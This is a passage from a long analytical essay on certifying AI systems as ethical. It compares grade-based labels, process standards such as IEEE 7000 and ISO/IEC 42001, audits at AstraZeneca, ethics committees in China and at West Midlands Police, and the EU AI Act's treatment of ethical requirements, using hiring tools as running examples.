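A tool that nobody has checked for discrimination therefore gets a C for fairness, because its servers run mostly on renewable energy and its suppliers treat their workers well. Both are good, but neither stops the tool from rejecting a woman because of her sex.

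Privacy has the same problem. One of its three criteria consists of a single question about whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The only possible answers are A for yes and G for no. A company that breaks the law but gets an A for the other two criteria scores 6/3 = 2 points, which is a C for privacy.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt do provide for a veto. If an indicator is a *negative anchor* and gets a G, its whole criterion gets a G. But the tables of questions don't mark any indicator as a negative anchor, and the veto would not have helped in these examples because it only sets the criterion's grade. One level higher, that G is still averaged with two good grades.

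To earn a real A for fairness during development, the maker must define fairness together with the people affected, use several metrics and publish its reasoning. But no question limits how unequal the results may be, so a maker that does all this could find a large gap between men and women, document it properly and keep its A.

### When the weakest part decides

In 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group compared two ways of combining grades. Schools average them, so a B in one maths test can make up for a D in another. Water inspectors set minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group recommended the second method, because every indicator is necessary for an ethical system and none can replace another. For example, checking for bias achieves nothing if the company doesn't act on what it finds.

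On that rule, the hiring tool above would get a G for fairness. Hauschke and Hildebrandt switched to averages without explaining why, although Hauschke had also been a member of the 2020 group. One possible reason is a drawback that the group itself mentioned. If the weakest part decides, a company has little incentive to improve anything else. The group suggested adding a "+" to reward such improvements. (The 2022 specification still lets the weakest part decide in one case. If a product uses several datasets, the worst one determines the answer to each question.)

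Neither version of the label combines the values into one overall grade. It shows them side by side and leaves the comparison to the reader. But an employer has to buy one tool or another, and a certificate has to be issued or refused, so someone has to combine them in the end. Here are three imaginary hiring tools:

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A | C | D |
| Accountability | A | C | A |
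| Privacy | A | C | A |
| Fairness | F | C | A |
| Reliability | A | C | A |
| Rounded average | B | C | B |
| Weakest part | F | C | D |

An employer who judges tools by their average grade will prefer Tool 1 to Tool 2, even though Tool 1 is close to the bottom of the scale for fairness. An employer who judges them by their lowest grade will prefer Tool 2 to Tool 3, because Tool 3 is one grade worse on transparency, even though it is two grades better on the other four values.

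Whether to average the scores is partly an ethical question, because an average assumes that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, and the gains and losses often go to different people. Tool 1's reliability mainly benefits the employer, while its unfairness harms the applicants. Averaging the two lets the employer's gain offset the applicants' loss without anyone asking the applicants whether they accept that.

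The opposite, "weakest part" rule protects people from that kind of trade, but it also means that no improvement in the other values can justify a loss in one. Many applicants would happily accept a slightly worse explanation of the result if the tool were much fairer and more reliable, but the rule wouldn't allow this.

A compromise would be to set a minimum for some values and average the rest. Someone would then have to choose which values get a minimum and how high to set it. Setting a minimum for fairness but not for transparency implies that fairness matters more in some sense, which is a moral judgement. Choosing weights for an average also requires a moral judgement, even if the weights are equal. In the VDE specification, equal weights make a criterion that includes recycling old servers count as much as the whole effort to prevent discrimination.

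When values conflict, the AI Ethics Impact Group suggested asking which solution leaves people with more options later. Suppose an employer records video interviews. Deleting the recordings at once protects applicants' privacy, but then nobody can review a rejection that an applicant wants to contest. Keeping them for three months leaves that option open. The question is useful but won't always give a clear answer, since a leaked recording can't be taken back either. The group thought regulators should rank the values for each kind of use, for example in negotiation with everyone affected, and that users could then go further according to their own preferences.

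### A different division for the media

The media industry has chosen a different list of parts. ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* (October 2026) announces a partnership on "ethical AI certification" between ABC, a British media auditor, and the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit that does similar work. AAM assesses publishers under eight headings: policies, disclosure, rights and permissions, human oversight, bias, privacy, staff training and risk management. Its auditors review a checklist and supporting documents, and check samples of AI-generated content for labels. They check for bias controls only if the publisher trains or modifies its own models. Publishers can fix any gaps before the decision, and AAM names only those that pass. AAM (2026) reported that the first to pass was the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, whose editor-in-chief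 said the process had led the staff to look at how they really worked and not only at their policies. These checks are useful, especially for readers who want to know whether a photograph is real. But the checklist doesn't cover whether a publisher should replace its reporters with AI, so a newspaper that replaced most of them could pass if it labelled the articles, kept some editors in charge and met the other requirements.

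### The case for having no separate ethics criterion

Someone who favours dividing ethics into parts can argue that a hiring tool is ethical if it respects privacy, treats groups fairly, works reliably, can explain its results and has someone responsible for it, because that is what people mean by "ethical". A separate score for ethics would count the same qualities twice, just as an extra decathlon score for "athletics" would reward the same jumps and throws again.

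On this view, a separate "ethics" criterion would count the same faults twice. If the tool that marks down mothers for career gaps gets a G for fairness and an A for the other four values, its average is 6/5 = 1.2, or a B. With ethics as a sixth criterion, the assessor gives it another G because it is unfair to mothers. The average rises to 12/6 = 2, or a C, although the assessor has found no new fault.

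Specific criteria are also more practical, because a company that fails on privacy knows which department has to act. If "ethics" were a criterion of its own, a company that failed it would have to ask the assessor what it meant, and the answer would probably be one of the other criteria or the assessor's personal opinion.

This defence works well for the career-gap tool. The tool has a real fault that belongs under the fairness criterion, and mentioning it again under another name would add nothing.

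However, the double counting matters only if the ratings are averaged. If the lowest rating sets the overall grade instead, the career-gap tool gets a G with or without the extra criterion. An ethics criterion that only repeats the others is then harmless, because it never changes the result. If it does change the result, it must cover something the others miss. Whether ethics is more than its parts therefore depends on whether such cases exist.

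### What the parts can miss

A tool that ranks job applicants by how unlikely they are to join a trade union could, it seems, meet some of the requirements of both schemes. Under CertifAIEd, its maker would have to state the tool's purpose explicitly, which it could do in one sentence. One question in the VDE specification is whether the maker has assessed all risks and classified the possible harms, including violations of rights. The best answer is that the risks are transparent, well documented and available to customers. A maker who openly told employers that the tool might violate applicants' right to join a union would therefore meet part of what an A requires.

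An assessor might still object to the tool. IEEE requires legal compliance, which would stop it in countries that protect union members. Elsewhere, the assessor could point to IEEE's definition of harmful bias, which is partly about people's autonomy and freedoms, but would have to stretch a criterion about bias to cover an objection to the tool's purpose.

IEEE mentions dignity under privacy, and Hauschke and Hildebrandt include damage to dignity in their definition of harm, but dignity is harder to find in the schemes' questions. Some people find automatic rejection degrading, for example. The VDE specification has five questions on human oversight, but each applies only to a particular kind of human involvement. If the tool rejects people by itself while an employee monitors it from a distance, the only question that applies is whether the tool's decision parameters are documented and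 can be changed. The maker could get an A on that question even if nobody ever opens an application.

Manipulation comes up only once, when the assessor has to ask whether experts have examined the consent process for subtle psychological pressure. That would catch a form that tricks applicants into sharing their data. It might not catch an interview chatbot that obtains consent properly, then uses friendly small talk to win an applicant's confidence and get her to mention that she hopes to have a baby soon.

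The questions also cover the people who label the data and child labour in the supply chain, but not the recruiters whom the tool replaces, or those who stay and gradually lose the ability to judge applications themselves.

Some harms don't appear in any part because they come from the combination. Suppose most warehouses in a city buy the same hiring tool. It is accurate, private, well explained and equally good for men and women, but like any tool it makes some mistakes. When managers made the decisions, one might have turned down a man with an unusual CV and the next might have hired him. Now he gets the same wrong answer from every warehouse that uses the tool, and he may not find a job even though each warehouse can show excellent grades. To get the best grade on one fairness question, a maker has to consider the wider social system around its tool, so a thoughtful maker might notice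 this problem, but no grade would fall because of it.

### Can one simply add more parts?

A gap in one list of criteria doesn't prove that every list must have one, so people who defend dividing ethics into parts have a good answer to these examples. If the union-avoidance tool passes, they can add a criterion about purpose, and if the chatbot passes, they can add one about manipulation.

This is roughly what happened to the VDE model. In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand revised it after comparing prominent ethics guidelines, international conventions and regulations. (Hillerbrand had also been in the 2020 group.) They found that the model lacked explicit principles, by which they mean rules about how to act, while values describe what is good. They also restored "justice" in place of "fairness", because it is broader and includes human rights, and added well-being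 as a value. Their new criteria include avoiding misuse, supporting human decision-making and considering the tool's impact on the just structure of society. An assessor using the last criterion might well catch the warehouse problem.

Martin and colleagues also give an example of a wrong that harms nobody. Software filters out a job applicant because of her gender, but she has already lost interest in the job. They use it to argue that assessing good and bad consequences isn't enough. The example arguably supports dividing ethics into parts, since a fairness test would count her rejection like any other. It is more of a problem for schemes that use likely harm to decide how closely to examine a system. If nobody is likely to be harmed, the assessor may never reach the fairness test.

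So the list can grow and improve, but people usually add a part after someone has noticed a problem that the existing parts missed, and noticing it requires a wider idea of ethics. Nobody could have concluded from the five VDE values alone that well-being was missing. New uses of AI will presumably raise more such problems, and an assessor who has only the list can't object to a system on those grounds until someone adds the missing part.

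An assessment could keep the parts and add one open question at the end, such as "Is there a serious objection to this system that none of the criteria covers?" The answer could work as a veto rather than a score, so it wouldn't count anything twice. It might be no for the career-gap tool, since fairness already covers the objection, but it would be yes for the union-avoidance tool. Two assessors may well disagree about what counts as a serious objection, which is the problem that led people to divide ethics into parts. They would probably agree about the union-avoidance tool and disagree about automatic rejection. Requiring the assessor to state the objection in writing, and a second assessor to share it, would limit the veto to the clearer cases.

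The AI Ethics Impact Group didn't think its six grades were enough either, and in 2020 it proposed a separate classification of uses, based on how much harm a system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. The classes run from 0, where ethics needs no special attention, to 4, where nobody should use an automated decision system. The group wrote that "only both steps together" can determine whether a system is ethical in a given situation.

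A hiring tool could therefore have six As and still belong in class 4. The group let regulators and users decide what is acceptable. Hauschke and Hildebrandt kept the grades but dropped the classes. Their specification sets no minimum for any use, though companies, users and governments may set their own.

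## Process standards and ethics committees: judging how questions were handled

The VDE specification leaves companies, users and governments to decide which grades are good enough. A process assessor examines how they make such decisions by finding out who took part, what they considered and what they changed as a result.

Assessors can agree much more easily on how an ethical question was handled than on its answer. Two assessors who disagree about whether a hospital's software may reject job applications that no one has read can still agree on whether the hospital discussed the question, whether nurses took part and whether someone wrote down the reasons. The moral disagreement remains, but it is now left to the people running the project, who know the setting better than an assessor does.

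Ethics committees are the main alternative to this kind of certification. Their members may also ask how a project came about, but they then say whether it should go ahead.

### From stakeholders to requirements in IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a standard for engineers who want to address ethical concerns while they are still designing a system. Suppose a hospital group is planning a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs.

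The design team starts by describing how the tool will work and in what setting, and by identifying everyone it could affect. Recruiters and applicants are the obvious groups, but its results also affect patients and the nurses already on the wards, who never use the software.

The team then elicits values from these people or their representatives, using questions from three traditions in moral philosophy: what benefits and harms would follow if many hospitals used the tool (utilitarianism), what years of using it would do to people's character (virtue ethics), and which principles respondents consider too important to give up (duty ethics). The virtue question might well raise the worry that recruiters would slowly lose the ability to judge an application, which the VDE label's questions do not cover. The team groups overlapping values, ranks them and gets management to agree to the ranking.

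Next, the team turns the values into requirements. "Respect for applicants" might become the rule that a person reads every application before the hospital rejects it. The engineers could then build a feature that blocks the rejection letter until a recruiter has opened the file. They record each link, so a later reader can trace a line in the technical specification back to a value, or check whether anyone built a feature for a given value.

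The team also looks for ways the requirements could fail. For example, a recruiter might open 300 files in ten minutes just to unblock 300 letters, so the engineers might add a check on reading time. Someone is responsible throughout for telling stakeholders how the team has dealt with their concerns.

Another hospital could follow the same steps, rank a quick reply above review by a person, and build a tool that rejects people within seconds. Both hospitals could conform to the standard. The discussions might persuade a hospital to drop the project, but one that heard strong objections, recorded them carefully and went ahead would be hard to fault on process alone.

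### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to an organisation rather than a design project. It is structured like ISO's older standards for managing quality and information security. It requires the organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself, have managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

The standard covers ethics mainly through an impact assessment, in which the organisation considers how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An auditor can check that the hospital group has a procedure for this, applied it to the hiring tool and took account of the result. But the standard doesn't define which consequences are bad enough to stop a project.

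| | Certifying a project against IEEE 7000 | Certifying an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How one team designed one system | How an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope |
| What a pass confirms | The team consulted stakeholders, ranked values and traced them into requirements | Policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments and internal audits exist and operate |
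| What follows for the product | Its requirements have a documented ethical origin | Its maker has a system for noticing and handling problems |
| What stays open | Whether the team chose the right values, and whether the product lives up to them | Whether any particular product is fair, safe or acceptable |

A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may cover only some of its departments, such as the one that makes its chatbot but not the one that sells its hiring tool. UKAS plans to accredit the certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Product certifiers work under a different standard, so a company would mislead customers by printing its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the hiring tool's box.

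### Fourteen weeks at AstraZeneca

Detailed accounts of ethics audits from the inside are rare. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed one for a year at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees. They joined meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. (AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate, which they disclose.)

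An ethics-based audit compares an organisation's conduct with moral principles. In AstraZeneca's audit, these were the company's own principles, which its board had published in November 2020. A year later, an outside firm examined the company's governance and then studied selected projects in depth. The firm relied on interviews and documents and did not test any models, and one employee remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

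The auditors first struggled to establish what they were auditing. One manager insisted that his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical techniques. AstraZeneca gave up on defining AI and listed examples instead. Its rules covered an automated test that sorts patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. This was practical, but it left the company without a full inventory of its systems, so the auditors depended on the business to help choose projects for closer inspection.

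Systems bought from suppliers were another problem. When the auditors asked how one had been trained, an employee said he had tried to get the data and failed. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that checks only the systems it builds itself may end up outsourcing its most sensitive projects.

People also had different ideas of what the audit was about. Researchers who worked with patients thought of risks to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. One interviewee often had to remind colleagues from data protection that AI ethics covers more than privacy. Specialists evidently narrow ethics to the part they know, even when no checklist restricts them to it.

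The audit changed how people at AstraZeneca talked about their work. Managers discussed the principles with their teams because they knew the auditors were coming. The auditors asked open questions. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when auditors and staff argued about how to measure a model's properties. They concluded that the main purpose of metrics in such an audit is to start ethical deliberation and inform design, not to decide whether a system is "ethical". They didn't measure whether the audit improved any system, and they write that audits without technical tests are "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects of self-learning systems over time.

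AstraZeneca may be fairly typical in these respects. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff and colleagues (2024) interviewed 34 people in the field across seven countries. They found that ethics audits copy the stages of financial audits but tend to be weak on involving stakeholders, measuring success and reporting to outsiders. They also note that the criteria can include a firm's own AI principles. A firm with undemanding principles will then find it easier to pass.

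### Making people record their choices

*capAI* (2022), by Floridi, Holweg, Taddeo and colleagues, is a more standardised procedure for such audits. The team wrote it to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act, then a draft, but meant it to go beyond legal compliance. It covers a system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, with questions at each stage about how the organisation prevents failures and what it would do about them.

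The company fills in a detailed internal protocol, which it normally keeps private. It also prepares a summary for the EU's public database and, optionally, a scorecard for customers covering the system's purpose, values, data and governance. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *A report from the Universities of Oxford and Bologna will help protect*, the scorecard also gives the contact details of whoever is responsible, which a rejected applicant may find more useful than a grade.

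Where values conflict, *capAI* requires an explicit statement of the trade-off. The maker of the hiring tool, for instance, would have to write down that it accepts less accurate rankings in return for explanations that applicants can follow. This helps limit what *capAI* calls "ethics shopping", picking principles from different sources to justify what one was going to do anyway. Some ethics shopping remains possible because, beyond the legal requirements, the organisation still defines the values it measures itself against.

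ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria, has gone further in making such decisions checkable. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) makes every criterion binary, so an audited organisation either complies or doesn't. Binary criteria can work for ethics if they concern who decides and how, though they otherwise seem a poor fit. ForHumanity has separate certification schemes for ethics committees and for top management, and its training curriculum covers "Ethical Choice", automation bias and deceptive design.

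A process criterion might require that a trained ethics committee choose the tool's definition of fairness and record its members' names and reasons in the minutes. An auditor can check whether this happened without knowing which definition is best. If the choice later turns out badly, people can look up who made it and why. Without such a requirement, an engineer at many companies would choose the definition by accepting the default in a software library.

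ForHumanity wants governments to approve the criteria, and it defers to each country's "shared moral framework". It supports gender equality itself, but according to its manual, it will leave gender equality out of the criteria for a country that doesn't hold the principle. In such a country, properly trained people could record a decision to favour men in a hiring tool, and the tool could in principle still pass. ForHumanity's reason is that elected officials should decide such questions. That is a good reason, but only in countries that elect their officials.

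### China's ethics committees

Chinese organisations that develop AI must now submit many of their projects to a committee that can reject them. China's general rules for ethics review in science and technology date from September 2023, and the government published them that October, as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) records. Ten government bodies then adopted specific measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them in early April. The AI measures took effect on issuance but are still a trial version. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains that the science ministry coordinates the system and the industry ministry and others supervise AI.

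China's measures on AI ethics review apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The person in charge of a project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable one. The application describes the algorithm, the data, the intended users and the ethical risks. Under the general procedure, at least five members must meet, including experts in AI, ethics and law. They normally decide within 30 days whether to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it, and they must give reasons for a rejection.

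The committee considers six matters. The first listed is human well-being, and the other five are familiar from other schemes: fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. On well-being, the committee asks whether the project has scientific and social value, whether its aims contribute to well-being, and whether its benefits justify its risks. This is close to the permissibility question, and the committee can reject a project on these grounds even if it would do well on the other five.

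After approving a project, the committee generally reviews it again within 12 months and can suspend or end it. Three kinds of system also need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene: those that merge humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, those that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The second review may be unnecessary if a licensing procedure already covers ethics.

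A company's own committee would probably be the only one to review its hiring tool. The same committee hears any appeal from the project leader. The measures require organisations to let their committees work independently, but members may still find it awkward to reject a product their employer has promised to investors.

People disagree about what counts as well-being. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes the reviews as confirming that technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the "Communist Party-led social order". An app that helps workers organise a strike could fail for undermining that order, while many people elsewhere would count the same feature in its favour. It is too early to tell how often the committees reject anything.

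### What the West Midlands committee changed

Researchers have studied a much smaller committee in England more closely. West Midlands Police's data analytics lab builds tools to predict, among other things, where crimes will happen and who will commit them. Since 2019, a committee of academics, lay members and people from policing and industry has reviewed the lab's work. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee advises whether each project should go ahead, change or be rejected, but the chief constable decides.

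Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, interviewed ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also went through the minutes. (Oswald has chaired the committee from the start, so this isn't an outsider's verdict, though the report contains plenty of criticism.)

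The clearest case of a project being stopped is a national project to predict serious violence. A police interviewee said it gave a 54 per cent prediction that a named person would commit a gun or knife offence within two years, which would mean that 46 of every 100 people it named would not. The committee repeatedly replied that this wasn't good enough. Then an error turned up in the code, and the true figure was much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

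A performance test might also have stopped this tool, but only if someone had set a pass mark. Predicting a rare crime correctly half the time could be statistically impressive. Whether it is good enough to justify sending an officer to someone's home depends on what happens during the visit, and the committee could consider that.

In another case the committee objected to the use of stop and search records, including searches that found nothing, in a tool for estimating which offenders would go on to commit more harmful crimes. Police stop some groups far more often than others, so such records can count against people who did nothing wrong. The lab removed the records of searches that had found nothing. According to one police interviewee, the model was no less accurate afterwards.

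The committee also asked whether other features in this tool could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, and the lab reported after an analysis that they could not. But some disputes have lasted years. An internal evaluation in 2022 recommended adding data on people whom the police suspected but had not charged, and the committee was still discussing this with the lab in June 2024.

Several police interviewees said they had acted on the advice, and one committee member said many projects had stopped. But no public document shows, project by project, whether the police followed the committee's recommendations. One member admitted that he had the impression of making a difference but couldn't see it. A police interviewee, by contrast, complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission that the committee has no power to give.

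The sharpest disagreement was about whether members could question a project's purpose. When discussing a model involving drones, members questioned whether the police should use them at all. A police interviewee thought this was out of order because the chief constable had already decided, and the committee's job was to advise on "how best to go about it". Some members replied that they could comment on whatever they liked. The terms of reference support the members, since advice on whether a project should go ahead is of little use if they can't ask what the project is for.

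Even this committee, which is free to raise any objection, concentrated on privacy and discrimination. Oswald and colleagues searched the minutes of 19 meetings and found "privacy" ten times and words for discrimination nine times. The committee's recorded comments referred explicitly to the right to a fair trial only once, although many of the tools concern people who haven't been convicted of the predicted crime. The minutes aren't a full transcript, and members often raised a concern without naming the right involved. Still, the committee didn't need metrics, so their availability can't explain its focus. Police data raises both issues constantly, and most community representatives asked about human rights also mentioned privacy.

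The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. Its work now includes large language models, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

### Consistency, independence and cost

A committee judges one case at a time, and another committee might have reached a different conclusion. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe this problem even in training. They asked trainees to identify ethical issues in realistic projects and match each one to a standard requirement, and in early pilots the trainees struggled with the matching. Profiling employees' behaviour, for example, could fall under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency. They write that the answer depends partly on the "subjective judgement of the evaluator".

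The choice of heading matters a great deal for a label with separate grades, because it determines which grade falls. It matters less for a committee, whose members can discuss an objection to the profiling under any heading.

Judges publish their reasons and later judges read them, which helps courts handle similar cases consistently. An ethics committee could do the same, but the West Midlands committee sometimes made recommendations without explaining them. The lab's staff then had to work out the objection from the minutes, and occasionally got it wrong.

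Independence is difficult under every arrangement. In ForHumanity's scheme, auditors must meet rules on independence and collusion, but the client defines the scope of the audit in its contract with the certification body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports similar criticism of the EU's system, where private assessors contract with the companies they assess. The West Midlands committee doesn't work for the lab, but it has no budget or powers of its own, and the police and crime commissioner's office provides its secretariat.

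The AstraZeneca audit took about 2,000 person-hours over 14 weeks, equivalent to between three and four people working full time. About four more people had spent 2020 and 2021 putting the principles into practice. At an assumed €50 an hour, the audit alone would have cost €100,000. Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate of €16,800 to €23,000 for certifying one system under the AI Act, though the two figures cover different things. A large company can afford this. A firm with ten employees would struggle to assemble a committee of five experts, which is presumably why China lets organisations use outside service centres.

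### Who is competent to assess

The people who carry out these assessments don't yet have a settled profession. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* summarises the government's worry that the quality of what they sell is unclear. The government's answer was to build a profession, with a list of the skills that different roles require alongside the planned code of ethics. Certificates for individual practitioners would come later, probably for auditors first. (IEEE's CertifAIEd programme already certifies individuals.)

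A year after the 2025 roadmap, the consortium in charge was still working on the code and the skills list, according to techUK's *One year on*. It was also mapping what information developers must give assessors, which would have helped at AstraZeneca. A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, had started work by then. Better measurement alone won't be enough, because the technical standards needed for quality control are still limited in number and scope, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

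In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium's vice-chair, Sharron Gunn, says she wants a profession "proud to adhere to a Code of Ethics". Such a code governs how assessors behave, for example whether they accept gifts from a client. Following it doesn't teach them to judge whether a hiring tool is acceptable, so an honest assessor may still judge badly.

Training for this second skill exists but is short. Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions last three hours, with half an hour of theory and 90 minutes of practice on a case. Trainees also practise weighing requirements against each other and defending the result. They start with a deliberately incomplete checklist and are encouraged to debate as they use it. Critics of such checklists warn that people who tick every box may think they have dealt with the ethics.

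The West Midlands study shows that a single case can require many kinds of knowledge. Some lay members had trouble following the technical papers and relied on the specialists, while police interviewees thought that members sometimes misunderstood police work. No individual is likely to have all this knowledge, which is a practical argument for committees. But someone who understands both the model and the police may still have no better claim than a local resident to decide how much surveillance residents should accept.

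### When good process leads to a bad result

A hospital could do everything this section describes, including consulting stakeholders, training its committee and keeping careful minutes, and still end up with a tool that turns away good nurses. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to existing schemes. They quote the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who wrote that from a process-based approach we learn what steps people took "but not what the outcome is of these steps". They argue that drivers trust a car because it has passed tests and someone follows up on accidents, and not only because the factory followed good practice.

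One comparison of ten schemes and frameworks, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and CertifAIEd, distinguishes outputs from outcomes. A hospital hiring tool's error rate in a test is an output, while its effect on who gets work and how well the wards run is an outcome. The comparison found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001 received the top rating for assurance and for covering the whole life cycle, but the lowest for impact.

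They propose an independent certificate with several tiers. A company could earn the lowest tier with evidence that many responsible firms already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of benefit in real use, much as a randomised trial outranks an expert's opinion in medicine. They expect the certificate to spread if large buyers start asking for it, as happened with SOC 2, an American auditing standard for data security.

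Such evidence would take some work to get for the hiring tool. If nurses stay longer than they did before the hospital bought the tool, the reason might be that the hospital also raised their pay. To separate the two effects, the hospital could choose at random which vacancies to fill using the tool, then compare the results. It would still learn little about the applicants it rejected, since it would never see them do the job. It would also have the evidence only after the tool had affected many applicants, so someone would have to decide beforehand, on other grounds, that trying it was acceptable.

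Someone must also decide which outcomes count as good. Suppose the tool fills vacancies in three weeks instead of eight and the new nurses stay longer, but rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. Patients and managers would probably call that a success, but the applicants might not. The union-avoidance tool could also produce excellent outcomes from the employer's point of view. And some wrongs don't appear in outcome data. For example, a tool might reject a woman because of her gender when she had already lost interest in the job.

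Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept part of this. They want the affected communities to define what benefit means for them, and they don't consider this a formality. But someone has to decide who belongs to the community, how to hear people who haven't applied yet, and what to do when patients and applicants disagree. These are questions about process, similar to those a team faces under IEEE 7000, and an assessor couldn't interpret the outcome figures without first checking how the organisation answered them.

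The objection to relying on process alone still stands. If the hospital's recruiters open every application but agree with the tool's ranking 99.9 per cent of the time, their reading may have become a formality, and nobody could tell from the minutes. Before launching the tool, the hospital could ask its ethics committee to list the results that would make the hospital withdraw it. An assessor could compare the actual results with that list after a year.

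## The EU AI Act: ethical choices left to lawmakers and standards bodies

A hospital that writes its own list of reasons for withdrawing a hiring tool can include as few as it likes, but in the European Union, lawmakers have made some of these decisions for it. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and attaches duties to others. Many of these duties began as ethical requirements, but lawmakers did not make every such requirement a duty.

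### From ethical requirements to legal duties

In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and treated "ethical" as a separate condition because law can lag behind technology or depart from ethical norms. It derived seven requirements from four principles, which *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

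The experts could not agree on which uses of AI are unacceptable no matter how well the system works. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) reports that the group had 52 members representing different interests and still had no "red lines" after nine months. The published guidelines mention only "critical concerns" about certain uses.

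The Commission cited the guidelines as an inspiration when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to write six of the seven requirements, all but accountability, into the law as general principles for all AI systems. The attempt failed, and the principles appear in recital 27 of the final text instead (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). A recital explains the purpose of a law but creates no duties of its own.

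Recital 27 describes the principles as non-binding and suggests using them as a basis for codes of conduct. Article 95 provides for such codes, which are voluntary and can cover the 2019 guidelines, environmental impact and inclusive design, among other things.

The binding duties apply mostly to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as hiring tools:

| Requirement in 2019 | What became of it in the Act |
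|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems: people must be able to oversee and override them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems: risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on data quality for high-risk systems; privacy remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Binding: instructions for organisations that use high-risk systems, and notices for people talking to a chatbot |
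| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: makers of high-risk systems must look for certain biases and ensure accessibility; inclusive design is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary, through codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding for high-risk systems: documentation, logs, quality management |

Well-being is the criterion closest to whether a system is worth having, and it was cut back the most in the Act. Fairness became narrower, because makers must look only for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. If a hiring tool marks down everyone who applies after midnight, many people would call that unfair, but it probably isn't discrimination in the legal sense.

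### Questions the Act answers itself

Lawmakers did draw red lines in Article 5, which now prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A parliament can draw such lines more easily than an expert group because it can outvote members who disagree.

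The Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace also applies to recruitment, according to the Commission's guidelines on the bans. An employer therefore may not use software like that in the emotion recognition trial to judge applicants' faces, whatever its error rates, and no assessor can certify it for that purpose. The Fraunhofer catalogue left open whether employers may use such software. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, and it has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

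Such details also matter in another Article 5 ban, which covers software that infers trade union membership from biometric data. The ban would apply to a tool that guessed job applicants' union membership from their faces, but not to one that guessed it from their CVs, although data protection and employment law would very probably stop the second tool.

Lawmakers also listed high-risk uses, which they allow under conditions. The list, which the Commission can amend, includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, as well as emotion recognition where it remains legal. By including hiring tools, lawmakers decided in general terms that employers may use them if the tools and their makers meet the requirements.

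### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a hiring tool, the maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which means checking the tool and its documentation against the Act's requirements. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, as toy manufacturers do.

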